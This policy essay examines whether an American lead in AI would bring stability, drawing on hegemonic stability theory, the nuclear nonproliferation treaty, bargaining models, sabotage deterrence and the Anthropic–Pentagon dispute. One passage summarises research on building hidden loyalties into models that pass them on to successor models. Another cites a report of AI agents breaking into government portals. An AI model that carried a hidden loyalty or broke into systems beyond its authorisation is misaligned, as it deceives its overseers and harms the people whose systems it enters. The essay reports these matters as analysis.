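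The weak point is the expectation that the other side will contribute. *From Traditional to Institutionalized Hegemony* proposes that a few great powers could together act as the world's stabiliser, but only if an institution organised them. Without one, they would not trust each other, know too little about what the others were doing, and break agreements when it suited them.

In a 1984 book, Keohane argued that institutions can outlast the dominance that helped create them. They let states check on one another, and maintaining one is easier than negotiating a replacement. States that expect to deal with each other for years also have reason to keep their word.

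One of the better arguments for a temporary lead in AI is that the leader could use its 12 or 24 months to set up an inspection agency that would still work after China caught up. But China would have to want to belong to the agency by then, and it would have little reason to join one designed to hold it back.

### Which AI goods need a leader

Gowa explains in *Rational Hegemons, Excludable Goods, and Small Groups* that critics of the theory also questioned whether free trade is a public good, because a country can open its market to some partners and shut out others. A leader in AI could likewise exclude some countries from much of what it might supply. These goods also differ in whether they depend on the best effort anyone makes or on the worst.

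| Good | What it mostly depends on | Who could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Research on making AI safe | The best research | Any capable developer that publishes its methods |
| Safety standards | The least careful frontier developer | At least the United States and China |
| Limits on the spread of dangerous models | The government with the loosest rules | The United States, China and the main chipmaking countries |
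| Defence against misuse | Good tools, and the places least able to use them | One leader for the tools, but every government for putting them to use |
| Access to AI's benefits | Suppliers' willingness to sell or share | Preferably several competing suppliers |

The United States cannot provide safety standards for the world by itself while China is only six to nine months behind in AI. If Washington banned its developers from releasing a model with some dangerous ability, a Chinese developer might release a similar one within a year. Limits on the spread of models are even more fragile, because nobody can recall a model once its developer has published the weights. The United States could enforce either the standards or the limits by itself only if it could make China comply. Even its chip controls depend on Dutch and Taiwanese cooperation.

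Defence against misuse fits the theory better. When Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview, one company's lead helped others repair their software. A government far ahead in AI could do this for whole countries. Plenty of spare compute would help, as spare oil once did. Webb and Krasner point out that an Arab oil embargo failed in 1967, when the United States could pump more oil to make up the loss. After 1973, when it no longer could, a similar embargo worked. With its large share of the world's AI compute, the United States could run defensive systems for an ally under cyberattack.

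But good tools protect only those able to use them. Ryan (2026) observes in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* that many developing countries have weak cyber defences and hospitals that could not cope with a surge of patients. These countries would need money and trained staff as well as a better model.

Of these goods, access to benefits depends least on a hegemon. A sole supplier can demand money or obedience in return for access, and a customer could refuse those demands if it had a second supplier. As Krasner argued about trade, the country that would lose least from a cut-off can threaten to impose one.

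### What the nonproliferation regime shows

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner wants the United States to use its lead "to enforce safety norms on the rest of the world". His model is nuclear nonproliferation. Countries got help with peaceful nuclear technology in return for accepting limits, which American military power ultimately backed. He calls this "the only path that's been shown to work".

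American power helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Washington pressed South Korea and Taiwan to give up their weapons programmes, and West Germany and Japan had less need for their own bombs while the United States protected them with its own. In 1963 Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine had them by the early 2020s.

But the regime did not grow out of the kind of lead Aschenbrenner recommends. The American proposal for international control failed in the 1940s, while the United States had a nuclear monopoly, and by the end of 1964 the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had all tested bombs. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature only in 1968, when the Soviet Union had thousands of warheads.

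The treaty needed Soviet cooperation from the start. The United States gave up a plan for a shared NATO nuclear fleet after the Soviet Union objected that it would bring West Germany too close to having nuclear weapons. The two superpowers then put forward identical drafts of the treaty in 1967. The Soviet Union was a founding member of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries are not secretly making bombs. Ryan describes the treaty and the agency's inspections as "designed for rivals as well as friends".

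Aschenbrenner doubts that an AI safety treaty would hold, because a country could gain too much by cheating. He accepts that arms control worked in the 1980s, when each superpower kept thousands of weapons and had little to gain by cheating. If a short lead in AI is decisive, this is a strong objection to a treaty that limits the leading countries themselves.

That objection is weaker against a treaty that mainly limits everyone other than the two rivals, as the nonproliferation treaty largely did. Both superpowers kept building missiles while working to keep nuclear weapons from other countries. The United States and China could likewise agree to keep the most dangerous models from terrorists and smaller states while continuing to compete. The nuclear precedent therefore supports joint action by two rivals at least as well as it supports leadership by one country.

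The treaty also divided its members into two classes. It recognises only the five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 as nuclear-weapon states: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Every other member had to renounce nuclear weapons. In return, the members with weapons promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. In 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely, and the five still have their weapons.

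The other members gave up an option but benefited because their neighbours gave it up too. They can also leave the treaty, as North Korea announced it was doing in 2003. A similar treaty on AI might fix a list of countries allowed to build frontier models. It could make the world safer while preserving the advantage of whichever countries were ahead when negotiators drew up the list.

Such a treaty would probably be harder to enforce than the nuclear one, because inspectors can measure nuclear fuel but cannot count the copies of a published model. Sharing the benefits of a technology can also spread its dangers. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Peaceful and dangerous uses overlap even more in AI, since a model that helps design medicines may also help design poisons.

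A dominant power can also block a regime. Ryan recalls that in 2001, after a decade of negotiation, the United States rejected a draft agreement on verifying the ban on biological weapons. He accepts that verification is difficult, and argues that the difficulty is a reason to start designing verification for AI early.

### A leader that ties its own hands

Followers have more reason to accept a leader that cannot change the rules whenever it likes. The political scientist John Ikenberry argued in 2001 that the winners of great wars can make their advantage last by joining institutions that limit how they use their power. Weaker states get some protection against being bullied or abandoned. The leader gets cooperation without constant threats, and the rules it helped write may survive its decline. He thought democracies were better at this because outsiders can follow their debates and their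 promises are harder to reverse quietly.

A country that leads in AI could bind itself by giving allies votes in the body that approves frontier models. It could also keep copies of its best models in allied data centres, under allied guard, or sign supply contracts that foreign courts could enforce. These measures would give allies some protection if a new president changed course. A promise to share AI's benefits, which is most of what proponents have offered so far, would protect them much less.

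The institutions of the international monetary system restrained the United States only until it badly wanted to do something else. *Hegemonic Stability Theories of the International Monetary System* describes how scholars credited American dominance with keeping the Bretton Woods system of fixed exchange rates going for 25 years. But in August 1971 the United States changed the system without asking its partners, when it stopped exchanging foreign governments' dollars for gold.

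A leader's promise to bind itself is therefore most believable while it still needs its followers. An American government that broke its promises now might lose Dutch chipmaking machines or Taiwanese chips. If it gained a decisive advantage, it could ignore the votes and take back the models, and only its own courts, legislators and voters could stop it. Followers would most need binding promises then, when they had the least power to enforce them.

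### Whether one great power means peace

William Wohlforth, another political scientist, argued in 1999 that a world with one great power should be peaceful. He reasoned that the United States was so far ahead that no other state could hope to replace it, so none would fight over who should lead. Power transition theory holds that war is most likely when a dissatisfied challenger approaches or passes the dominant state, which also implies that a very large lead is safer than a small one.

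Nuno Monteiro replied in 2011 that this rules out only wars between great powers. The United States had been at war for 13 of the 22 years since the Cold War ended, always against much weaker opponents. A weak state that quarrels with the only great power has nobody to protect it, which gives it a strong reason to want nuclear weapons.

Both could be right. A war between great powers might kill more people than all the smaller wars of those 22 years combined, so preventing one could justify even a sharp increase in small wars. The people who live where the small wars happen would suffer most of the harm, without having had a say.

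Wohlforth's argument depends on a lead so large and obvious that rivals stop trying, and a lead of six to nine months in AI falls far short of that. China also has nuclear weapons and far more factories than Iraq or Serbia ever had. If the American lead did become overwhelming, Monteiro's argument would apply to any small state on bad terms with Washington. Such a state would have good reason to steal model weights or build a nuclear bomb, so American dominance would encourage the spread of weapons it was supposed to contain.

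## How a rival facing permanent inferiority may act

Unlike a small state on bad terms with a dominant power, China could do a great deal about an American lead in AI, but it would have to act before the lead became overwhelming. It might bargain, work harder to catch up, sabotage American data centres or, in the worst case, go to war. Scholars disagree about whether a wide lead makes such a war less likely.

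### Rising powers and declining powers

Power transition theory expects war when a dissatisfied challenger draws level with the leader. The political scientist A.F.K. Organski set it out in a 1958 book. He thought the strongest state shapes the international order to suit itself and its friends, and a much weaker state has to accept that order even if dissatisfied. Later versions often count a challenger as level once it has 80 per cent of the leader's power.

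Organski and Jacek Kugler tested the theory in *The War Ledger* (1980). They compared pairs of the strongest states over periods of about 20 years, starting in the 1860s, and measured power by economic output.

| Relative power of the pair | Observations | Major wars |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal | 4 | 0 |
| Roughly equal, neither overtaking | 6 | 0 |
| Roughly equal, one overtaking the other | 10 | 5 |

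The link between overtaking and war is quite strong. If the five wars had fallen at random on these 20 observations, all five would have landed in the bottom row less than 2 per cent of the time. But the argument for a wide lead depends on the top row, where the evidence is much weaker, because its four observations would have escaped all five wars by chance about 28 per cent of the time.

Critics also point out that a rising state has good reason to wait, since it will be stronger later. Organski first expected challengers to attack shortly before they caught up, but he and Kugler later found that the wars came after. Dissatisfaction is also hard to measure. The United States overtook Britain without a war, and the usual explanation is that it was fairly content with the British order. That explains little unless researchers can tell whether a state is content before they know whether it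 fought.

China would be hard to classify. Its economy is about two-thirds the size of America's at market exchange rates but larger after adjusting for local prices, so whether it has passed parity depends on the measure. Its foreign minister, Wang Yi, has called both for upholding the post-war international order and for reforming global governance.

Dale Copeland argued in *The Origins of Major War* (2000) that great powers start major wars when they expect a deep and unavoidable decline in power but still have some chance of winning. Germany's leaders in 1914, for example, feared that Russia would soon be too strong to defeat. Copeland thought this danger was greater when there were only two great powers, because even the weaker one had only one rival to beat.

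Organski's account implies that the United States should want a lead so wide that China has no hope of closing it. Copeland argues that the most dangerous period is while such a lead is growing, because China can foresee the outcome and still act to prevent it. They could both be right, in which case the United States would have to go through that dangerous period to reach a safe lead.

Japan in 1941 is a worrying precedent. The United States was building a navy that Japan could not match, and that summer it cut off Japan's main oil supply. Japan's leaders doubted they could win a long war, but they attacked in December because their position would only get worse. The parallel is limited, because Japan was also trying to conquer China and its enemy did not have nuclear weapons.

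Most declining powers have behaved more sensibly. Paul MacDonald and Joseph Parent examined 18 cases since 1870 of great powers falling in rank, and reported in 2011 that the declining power cut back its commitments in 11 to 15 of them. China also has reasons to expect its position to improve. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are "probably many years behind", AsiaOne reported, but a government that expects to catch up in ten years has much less reason to gamble than one that expects never to. Most of Beijing's known responses to the American lead, such as building up its own chip industry, are what a country preparing for a long competition would do.

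### Defence that looks like attack

Even a government that wants only to protect itself can frighten its rival. In a *security dilemma*, the steps one state takes for its own safety make another less safe, and the other's response can leave both worse off. Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the dilemma is most severe when attacking is easier than defending and states can't tell defensive weapons from offensive ones.

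AI has the second of those problems. Bessent described the American lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers use in cyberattacks. A model that can find flaws in American software for engineers to fix can also find flaws in Chinese software, and Beijing has to trust what Washington says about how it will use the model.

In the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026), Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society says that the United States and China each want to stop the other from gaining a technological chokepoint over them. China already has one in rare earths, and its use of that chokepoint presumably makes Americans more eager to keep their advantage in chips.

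### Why a generous promise can fail

Wars destroy things that both sides could have shared, so there is nearly always a bargain both would prefer to fighting. James Fearon argued in 1995 that one reason rational governments sometimes fail to reach it is the *commitment problem*, in which a deal fails because one side will later have the power and motive to break it. Robert Powell showed in 2006 that large, rapid shifts in power cause this problem in many settings.

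Suppose two countries are dividing something worth 1 today, and the future counts four times as much as the present, so the total at stake is 5. If they fight now, the winner takes everything. The rival would win with probability 0.4, and fighting would reduce its payoff by 0.5. If they don't fight, the leader will soon be so strong that the rival can keep only 0.05 of whatever they divide later.

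| What the rival gets | Value to the rival |
|---|---|
| War now | 0.4 × 5 − 0.5 = 1.5 |
| Everything today, but only 0.05 later | 1 + 4 × 0.05 = 1.2 |
| A guarantee of 0.4 today and 0.3 later | 0.4 + 4 × 0.3 = 1.6 |

The leader cannot secure peace through concessions today, even if it concedes everything. The guarantee could secure peace, and the leader would prefer it to war. If war also reduces the leader's payoff by 0.5, fighting is worth 0.6 × 5 − 0.5 = 2.5 to it, while the guarantee leaves it with 5 − 1.6 = 3.4. But the rival knows that once the leader is stronger, it can cut the rival's share from 0.3 to 0.05.

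In this example, the guarantee also depends on how much the rival trusts the leader. If q is the probability the rival gives to the leader keeping its word, the guarantee is worth 0.6 + q, and the rival prefers it to war only if q is at least 90 per cent. If the leader hands over everything today and promises 0.3 later, q needs to be only 30 per cent. If the rival could defend 0.275 later on its own, it could accept 0.4 today without trusting the leader.

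A war between the United States and China could go nuclear, so a loss of 0.5 is far too low. In this example, once the rival would lose more than 1.4 from war, it prefers peace even if it gets only 0.4 today and 0.05 later. The commitment problem therefore gives more reason to expect China to launch attacks that would bring it smaller losses and be easier to deny than to expect it to start a nuclear war.

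### The deals offered to China

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner proposes that the United States offer China a deal once it is clear that the United States will decisively win. The United States would guarantee "noninterference in their affairs" and share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous weapons. He proposes this partly to avoid a last-ditch attempt to sabotage Western projects.

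China might well accept at that point, since it would have no better option. But its best chance to sabotage those projects would come earlier, while the outcome was still in doubt. A promise made now about what Washington will do after winning would work only if China had something like the 90 per cent trust in the example.

Aschenbrenner gives Beijing little reason for such trust. He dismisses a treaty on AI safety because each side would be too tempted to break it. In his favour, an American government that had already won would have less to gain by cheating. But he describes the Chinese Communist Party as a regime that put a million Uyghurs in camps and crushed a free Hong Kong. Americans who agreed with him might feel obliged to interfere if they could do so safely. Amodei went further in 2024 and listed preventing human rights abuses inside authoritarian countries as one use of a lead.

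In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposed isolating the worst adversaries until they were better off "taking the same bargain as the rest of the world", which was to stop competing with democracies in exchange for a share of AI's benefits. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* quotes this proposal and predicts "a rude awakening" for anyone who expects a superpower to go along with it.

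This bargain is harder to make credible than Aschenbrenner's. China would give up its own frontier AI, which might protect its share later, in exchange for access to AI that the coalition could withdraw. A small country that could never have built such models would lose much less by accepting.

China's leaders also know what happened to others who relied on such promises. Muammar Gaddafi gave up Libya's nuclear weapons programme in 2003, and in 2011 a NATO air campaign helped rebels overthrow him. Ukraine gave up the nuclear weapons on its territory in the 1990s in return for assurances that Russia later broke. The United States left its nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018, although international inspectors had reported that Iran was complying.

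A great power can accept a lower position peacefully. In 1990 Mikhail Gorbachev agreed that a reunited Germany could belong to NATO. But the Soviet Union still had tens of thousands of nuclear warheads, so its survival did not depend on American goodwill. Amodei hopes for an "eternal 1991", yet in 1991 Moscow kept a deterrent that the United States could not remove.

The most convincing American guarantee would leave China able to protect itself. Washington could accept limits on missile defence and on tracking Chinese submarines. It could also agree to a shared limit on both countries' frontier models, with inspectors in each other's data centres. If the two countries took small steps in turn, either could stop when the other cheated, before the balance had shifted far.

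Washington could also deliver some of the benefits early, for example by relaxing chip controls. China would then have to trust the United States less, but the United States would have to trust China more, because China could take the chips and race ahead. A treaty would help somewhat, though two-thirds of the Senate would have to approve it and a later president could withdraw, as George W. Bush did in 2002 from the treaty limiting missile defences.

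All of these measures would limit what the United States could do with its lead. A government could accept them if it wanted the lead in order to slow down safely, but not if it wanted the power to dictate terms, because its rival would trust the promise only if the rival could refuse those terms.

### Sabotage as deterrence

China might turn to threats if it cannot rely on American promises. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who now leads AI at Meta, describe a system they call mutual assured AI malfunction, in which rivals sabotage any country's attempt to gain dominance through AI. They might begin by spying and secretly corrupting a training run, then hack power supplies and, as a last resort, bomb data centres. Knowing this, no country would make the attempt.

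The three think something like this already exists, because data centres are large, fragile and hard to hide. They want governments to make it more stable by agreeing on what would provoke an attack, keeping data centres away from cities and allowing inspections. If the system worked, China would not have to trust an American promise. The United States would have to give up any plan for decisive superiority, but it would also be protected from a Chinese attempt to gain it.

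In the earlier example, a weaker rival might find sabotage attractive. Suppose it gets 0.4 today and expects only 0.05 later, which is worth 0.6 in total. If it commits sabotage, it loses 0.2, including the effect of likely retaliation, but has a 50 per cent chance of raising its later share to 0.3. Its total is then worth 0.9. Sabotage stops being worthwhile if severe retaliation pushes the loss above 0.5.

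Critics, including some at RAND, doubt that such threats would be as stable as nuclear deterrence. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, while a dangerous AI project may look much like an ordinary one. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold calls this an observability problem. American companies already keep their best models private for months, so China might attack too late, or attack a project that posed no threat. Sabotage may also delay a project only briefly if the developer has copies of its model elsewhere. Bombing a data centre on American soil could start the war the threat was supposed to prevent.

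Supporters can reply that deterrence doesn't require certainty. A large project employs thousands of people, some of whom leak information, and even a modest chance of losing a data centre that cost tens of billions of dollars might make a government hold back. The threat would probably discourage an open bid for dominance, but it would also encourage a government to hide the attempt or rush to finish it before anyone noticed.

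The Cairo Review warns that uncertainty about who is ahead could itself prompt pre-emptive attacks on data centres. The danger depends on what leaders believe, so it exists even if a lead would not be decisive. American proponents of a lead may add to it whenever they publish essays arguing that the winner will dominate for ever. Beijing's own plans do not treat AGI as a route to permanent dominance, and its apparent doubt about that outcome is one of the better reasons to expect restraint.

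Taiwan is the obvious place for a crisis. Bauschard cites a March 2025 FP Analytics report warning that Beijing might act against the island if it thought American companies were close to AGI. A war that stopped TSMC's factories would slow American developers badly. It would hurt Chinese developers too, since they depend on chips made there, but each new restriction leaves China with less of that supply to lose. Tighter chip controls may therefore weaken one of China's reasons for leaving Taiwan alone. The controls are only a small part of that decision, which would also involve nationalism, the risk of defeat and damage to the rest of China's economy.

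### Whether China would accept second place

Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that Beijing will not agree to slow AI development on terms that leave it permanently behind. They recommend that Washington threaten to throttle China to get a deal that binds both countries.

This would make the lead something to bargain with rather than keep. It could work, because a government that expects to fall further behind has more reason to accept a limit on both sides. But a threat also makes sabotage more attractive, unless Beijing believes that the throttling will end once it agrees. American policy currently gives little sign that it would. After the November summit, Bessent spoke of making sure that "the proper chip restrictions are in place" and did not describe them as negotiable. Amodei also wants tighter controls, even though he accepts that a global slowdown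 needs China's cooperation. Lee asks what cooperation on frontier safety would look like while the United States restricts China's access to the compute that frontier models need.

China's public position is close to what Salib predicts. After the September summit, Wang Yi said that Trump and Xi had agreed to base relations on "respect, fairness and reciprocity". He said fairness included "not seeking unilateral absolute advantage", according to Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). Reciprocity meant that neither country stands above the other, and respect covered each country's choice of social system. An offer of noninterference would satisfy the demand for respect if China believed it, but a permanent American lead would be hard to reconcile with fairness or reciprocity as Wang defined them.

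In October, Wang proposed that China and the United States discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). A foreign ministry spokesman had said in September that China wanted the United Nations to have a central role.

These are weak evidence of what China would do. A country that is behind naturally objects to absolute advantages and might object less if it took the lead. Beijing also hasn't offered to limit its own developers. But if Chinese leaders even partly believe what Wang said, they would see Amodei's invitation to stop competing as a demand for surrender.

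### The talks since September 2026

The two governments have at least begun to talk. Besides the channel for AI incidents, they agreed in September to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House scheduled the first session of the new AI dialogue for November. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that Bessent suggested discussing uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups.

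Bessent described the aims more fully on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release and wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also warned against illusions about the two sides' differences.

Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reports that OpenAI's agents broke into an Australian government portal and several American government sites. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese military network, Beijing would have to decide quickly whether it was an accident or the start of an attack. A working alert channel could be very valuable then, but only if Beijing believed the American explanation.

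The Shenzhen understanding that humans should be involved in military decisions does not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that the governments have yet to decide which operations count as major and how much human participation is enough. Joe Biden and Xi had already agreed in November 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, so the new understanding covers more but has no firmer basis.

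None of this deals with the commitment problem. The published aims of the dialogue concern accidents, terrorists and runaway AI, which threaten both countries whoever is ahead. They do not cover how large the American lead may become or what the United States would promise not to do with it. Starting with shared dangers is sensible, since governments that cannot agree on how to report an accident are unlikely to agree on inspections of each other's data centres. But the lead could keep growing while they discuss the easier subjects.

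Xi and Trump agreed at Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for what Beijing calls "strategic stability", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). They are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Tariff cuts and a trade truce that expires on 10 January 2027 will probably take up much of that meeting.

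## Whether power held by a democracy stays reversible

If the United States gained a large lead in AI, both Chinese leaders and Americans would have to trust it. Proponents of such a lead think Americans safely could, because voters, judges and journalists could still correct a democracy that misused its lead. They think nobody could ever remove a dictatorship that won the competition.

Removing the people who hold a power is easier than removing the power itself. American voters voted George W. Bush's party out of the White House in 2008, but the National Security Agency (NSA) went on collecting Americans' phone records in bulk, as it had since 2001, until Congress ended the practice in 2015.

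### How a dictatorship could lock itself in

Soldiers sometimes refuse to act against their own people, and Aschenbrenner fears that obedient machines would remove this check on rulers. In 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. He went to prison, and other commanders carried out the order. Two years later, Soviet special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament during a coup, which collapsed within days.

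China has already automated much of its surveillance. In Xinjiang, police use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a system that combines data from cameras, checkpoints and phones. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the system's mobile app in 2019 and found that it prompted officials to investigate people for things like using too much electricity or avoiding their front door. According to leaked documents from 2017, the system flagged more than 24,000 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious in a single week. Officials sent over 15,000 of them to camps.

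But officials still had to make the arrests. Xinjiang advertised about 100,000 security jobs in the year to July 2017, so at that stage the technology supplemented human police more than it replaced them. In late 2022, crowds in several Chinese cities protested against pandemic lockdowns. Police traced some of the protesters through their phones, but the government dropped most of its restrictions within weeks. It also had economic reasons to drop them, but it could hardly ignore its people.

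Lock-in by the Chinese government is therefore a forecast, though a reasonable one. Martin Beraja and colleagues found in *AI-tocracy* (2023) that local governments in China bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest, and that the purchases reduced later protests. If robots could also make the arrests, it would not matter if a general refused orders, as Xu did.

An American lead would do little to prevent this inside China. Police can sort through camera footage with models well behind the frontier, and a government six to nine months behind would get each new tool of repression only that much later. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei accepts that AI-enabled totalitarianism may be "the default outcome within China". He hopes a coalition of democracies could limit it from outside, but that would take far more power than the United States has now.

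### The same machines in a democracy

Democracies also rely on people who refuse orders. On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many of the soldiers and police moved slowly, and 190 Assembly members got inside and voted to lift martial law within hours. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office four months later, and noted that the soldiers' and police officers' passivity had helped the vote go ahead. A drone force that fully obeyed the president's orders might have kept the members out.

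This could affect how much the two kinds of government differ. Suppose, for example, that an illegal order works only if every commander involved obeys it. Each commander decides independently, with a 90 per cent chance of obeying in a dictatorship and a 70 per cent chance in a democracy.

| Commanders who must obey | Chance the order works in the dictatorship | Chance it works in the democracy |
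|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 73% | 34% |
| 1 | 90% | 70% |

The order is about 150 times more likely to work in the dictatorship than in the democracy if there are 20 commanders, but only about twice as likely if there are three. The democracy's officers are no less principled, but there are fewer of them to refuse. Real commanders watch one another, so refusals tend to cluster, and a president planning a coup would try to appoint loyal people. The numbers are invented, but with any similar set, the democracy's advantage shrinks as the number of commanders falls.

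Amodei has the same worry, that there are too few "fingers on the button". His January essay lists the actors he fears might use AI to seize or abuse power. The Chinese Communist Party comes first, followed by democracies that are competitive in AI, undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies. He compares democracies to an immune system, which people need but which can turn on them, and says some democracies' safeguards are already eroding. He still wants to arm democracies with AI, within limits.

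In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine how a small group could seize power even in an established democracy. A president could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that are openly loyal to him. An AI company's leaders, or a few of its engineers, could build a hidden loyalty into a model, which might then pass that loyalty on to the models it helps design. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan a coup, write malware or design weapons.

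Part of having a lead is having an unusually capable model that only a few people can use. Such a model is dangerous at home for much the same reason that it is useful against China. The three recommend training models to refuse to help with a coup, auditing them for hidden loyalties, and giving several institutions access to the strongest systems so that each can check the others. Only the last measure spreads the lead within the country, and none requires the country to give it up.

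### Anthropic against the Pentagon

In 2026, Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, fought over who may limit the government's use of AI. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out what happened, much of which is undisputed.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but they always forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked the model to do, and had no technical means of enforcing these limits.

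In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic dropped most of its limits but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI allows surveillance that existing law was not written to address. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told him that the concerns were "understandable", but that other suppliers would never hold a veto over the department. Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either label it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits.

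Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military.

The Pentagon had a respectable argument for rejecting the limits, since voters can remove a president but not Amodei. America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* says that officials accountable to the president and the public should decide how to fight wars. It adds that a supplier able to withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it doesn't intend sabotage. Under Secretary Emil Michael also claimed that Anthropic had wanted the Pentagon to call for permission whenever it needed an exception, and that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. Amodei had already told the Pentagon that Anthropic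 didn't object to that use.

Two courts then reached different results under different statutes. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled in California that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it, and had given the company no chance to respond first. She pointed out that Hegseth had been ready to declare Anthropic essential to national security days before he called it a threat. The day after the formal designation, Michael wrote to Amodei about a new contract: "I think we are very close here". Lin also said that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

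On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation, two to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but said the law concerns "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude after delivery. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that it was enough for the court that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory send updates.

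Anthropic asked the full appeals court in October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

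The dispute gives some support to the claimed asymmetry. A company publicly refused its own country's military, sued the government, won in one court and kept selling its product. In China, by contrast, the billionaire Jack Ma criticised financial regulators in October 2020, and within days the authorities had stopped his company Ant's share sale. He then largely disappeared from public view for months.

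But Anthropic's limits did not last. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported the Pentagon's plans before the appeals court had ruled. OpenAI had announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break in February. Amodei called the safeguards in that deal "safety theater" in an internal memo, though he was describing a competitor. A contract with one supplier is a weak protection for liberty if the government can switch to another.

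The appeals court's reasoning could also make it harder to carry out the proposal to train models to refuse to help with a coup. The majority treated the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude as a reason to call the company a risk. The Pentagon could accept a restriction on helping with coups without giving up anything it says it wants, because a coup is not a lawful use. But a developer that has watched Anthropic lose its military business may hesitate to sell the government a model that refuses orders.

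### The condition of American democracy

Whether a democratic government can be corrected depends on its institutions, and by most expert measures American institutions have weakened. Bright Line Watch regularly asks several hundred political scientists to rate American democracy from 0 to 100. Their average rating fell from 67 in November 2024 to 55 in February 2025. In its 2026 report, V-Dem, a research institute in Gothenburg that combines the judgements of thousands of experts, did not class the United States as a liberal democracy for the first time in over 50 years, though it still counted the country as an electoral democracy. The sharpest decline was in Congress's ability to check the president, one of the most important safeguards for AI.

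These scores depend on the judgement of academics, many of whom dislike Trump. In a 2024 paper, the political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng looked at more objective signs, such as how often governments lose elections, and found little evidence that democracy was declining worldwide. But their data end before Trump's second term. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights and civil liberties, still classed the United States as free in 2026.

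In December 2025 the US Supreme Court also refused to let Trump deploy the National Guard in Chicago while a lawsuit continued, and he soon said he would withdraw Guard troops from Chicago, Los Angeles and Portland. Voters, judges and state governments can evidently still resist a president who wants to use force at home, though they have not yet had to resist one with an automated army.

Trump said in September 2026 that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. He was rejecting regulation of AI companies and probably did not mean that nobody should check the president. Still, the argument for a democratic lead depends on institutions that work even when the president lacks those qualities, or is strong and wants to stay in office past the end of the term.

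### Safeguards, and which of them are law

In June 2026 Amodei proposed several limits on the American government's use of AI. He wants autonomous weapons to be subject to oversight by courts, legislation and senior officials, perhaps with a judge or legal panel holding an "off switch". He would ban their use against Americans. People facing legal or regulatory action would get access to AI at least as good as what the government uses against them. He would also stop agencies from buying Americans' personal data in bulk from private companies, because AI can infer people's loyalties from scattered details that no human analyst would have time to read.

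| Safeguard | Position in American law |
|---|---|
| No autonomous weapons against Americans | An 1878 law limits the military's role in policing, with exceptions, and says nothing about such weapons |
| Human judgement over autonomous weapons | A Pentagon directive, which the department can rewrite |
| A court-controlled off switch | A proposal; judges can order officials to stop but must rely on them to obey |
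| No bulk purchase of personal data | The House of Representatives passed a bill in 2024, but the Senate did not |
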